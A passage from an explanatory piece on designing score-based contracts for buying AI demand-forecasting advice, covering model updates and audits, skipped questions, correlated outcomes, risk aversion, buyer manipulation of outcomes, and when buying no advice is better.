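### Model updates and audits

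Payment by score already discourages a seller from switching to a much worse model. The skilled seller would lose $16 in pay per question by switching to a model that always forecasts 50%, so the switch would be worthwhile only if it saved more than $16 per question.

A slightly worse model is harder to notice. If accuracy fell from 70% to 65%, the retailer would need about 550 questions to detect the drop, which would take most of the year. But if the seller reported its new beliefs honestly, it would bear most of the loss, with its pay falling by $7 per question and the retailer's gain by $3. The retailer can therefore let the seller update its model, as long as the seller gives notice and labels each forecast with the version that made it. Running the old and new versions side by side on about 40 questions would usually reveal a new version that was no better than guessing.

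The retailer should count losses from zero again after an update. Otherwise a seller that had already made $5,000 could run a useless model for about 300 questions before its total reached −$1,000. The retailer should also restart the count if an audit finds an unannounced update.

For the audit, the seller logs the model, instructions and data behind every forecast. Each quarter, an auditor picks 20 forecasts at random and reruns them. If the seller had used a cheaper model for one forecast in ten, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of those forecasts, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

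The US government gives its agencies similar advice. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) asks agencies to test AI systems before purchase, where practicable, in conditions close to real use, and strongly encourages performance-based contracts. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, contracts must also let agencies monitor the systems regularly. The retailer in this example has little need to test the service before signing, because even random advice is no worse than its own coin tosses. But if its staff could already forecast demand well, following an untested seller's advice could cost it a lot.

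### Where the contract breaks

The retailer can let the seller skip questions and charge it only for those it answers. Otherwise, a skilled seller may refuse the contract because it truly believes that many of the questions have even odds. If it can learn something about only a fifth of the 600 questions, it expects 0.2 × $16 = $3.20 per question, which is less than the entry charge. The retailer would then miss out on advice worth an average of $8 per question. If the seller can skip questions, it answers about 120 and earns $12 on each, before research costs.

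Some useful advice is still lost. A seller who believes the chance is between 40% and 60% expects to earn less than $4, so it skips the question, even though a forecast of 59% would be worth $18 to the retailer. Lowering the charge to $1 would narrow the range to 45–55%, but an ignorant seller would then profit if the share of "yes" answers drifted above 55%, so the retailer would have to keep its baseline more accurate. Any contract that keeps unskilled sellers out will also deter sellers with some honest beliefs.

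A heatwave can raise demand for cold drinks in every store at once, so the seller's success on one question may be correlated with its success on others. If questions come in groups of ten and success within a group has a correlation of 0.2, the 600 questions carry as much information as 214 independent ones. The standard deviation of the skilled seller's yearly pay rises from $1,800 to about $3,000, and the seller's chance of reaching the $1,000 loss limit rises to around 20%. The retailer can restore the original protection by raising the limit to about $2,800 and the deposit to match.

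A cap on the losses from each group would also protect the seller, but it would weaken the penalty for exaggerated forecasts. Numerai uses such a cap in a second tournament, Signals, where a participant can gain or lose at most 3.5% of their stake in each round. Shrinking all payments by the same proportion is safer for the retailer.

Some small companies would refuse a coin toss that wins them $200 or loses them $100. A seller just cautious enough to refuse this bet, who believes the chance is 70%, would report about 61% under this contract. The retailer would still place the right order, because the order depends only on whether the report is above or below 50%. If the retailer needed accurate probabilities, it could halve the payments and the entry charge, and the seller would report about 64%. But this would also halve the reward for research, so paying in lottery tickets may be better.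 Caution should matter much less to a large company.

**The buyer may control the outcome.** If the retailer runs out of stock, it may record low sales even though demand was high. It could also lie about sales. By making a correct forecast look wrong, it would collect $96 instead of paying $64, a gain of $160. The sales figures should therefore go directly from the tills to the third party.

IEA Wind recommends leaving out periods in which unavailable turbines or instructions from the grid operator reduced a wind farm's output, because the forecaster has no influence over them. The retailer could similarly cancel questions when it changes a price or runs out of stock, but it could then cut a price late in the week to avoid a payment it was about to owe. It should therefore have to announce prices and stock levels before the seller makes its forecast, and pay the full $64 if it departs from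 them.

If the retailer asks ten questions a year, the skilled seller expects to make $120 a year with a standard deviation of $232, and loses money in 35% of years. A guesser makes money in 17% of years. It would take nearly four years to collect enough results to tell a seller who is right 70% of the time from a guesser. The retailer could buy as a group with 59 others that have ten questions each, provided their questions are not all about the same events.

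### When to buy no advice

With ten questions a year, even perfect screening would leave the retailer only $280, which would not pay for drafting the contract. If the legal work, record-keeping and audits cost $5,000 a year, the retailer needs about 180 questions a year to break even.

Larger stakes make the advice more valuable but do not make skill easier to detect. If each of the ten decisions won or lost $10,000, skilled advice would be worth $40,000 a year. Raising the payments in proportion would make each wrong forecast cost the seller $10,000, including the entry charge, and few small companies would accept that. The retailer would do better to check the seller's results for other customers with similar questions, and to buy nothing if no such results exist.

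The retailer should also find out how well a cheap general-purpose model forecasts. If the model is right 65% of the time, it is worth $30 per decision, and the skilled seller can add only $10. With the cheap model's forecasts as the baseline, the seller would earn an average of $7 per question, or $3 after the entry charge. The seller will refuse the contract if its research costs more than $3 per question. The retailer could lower the charge, but it should use the cheap model alone if the research costs more than $10 per question.
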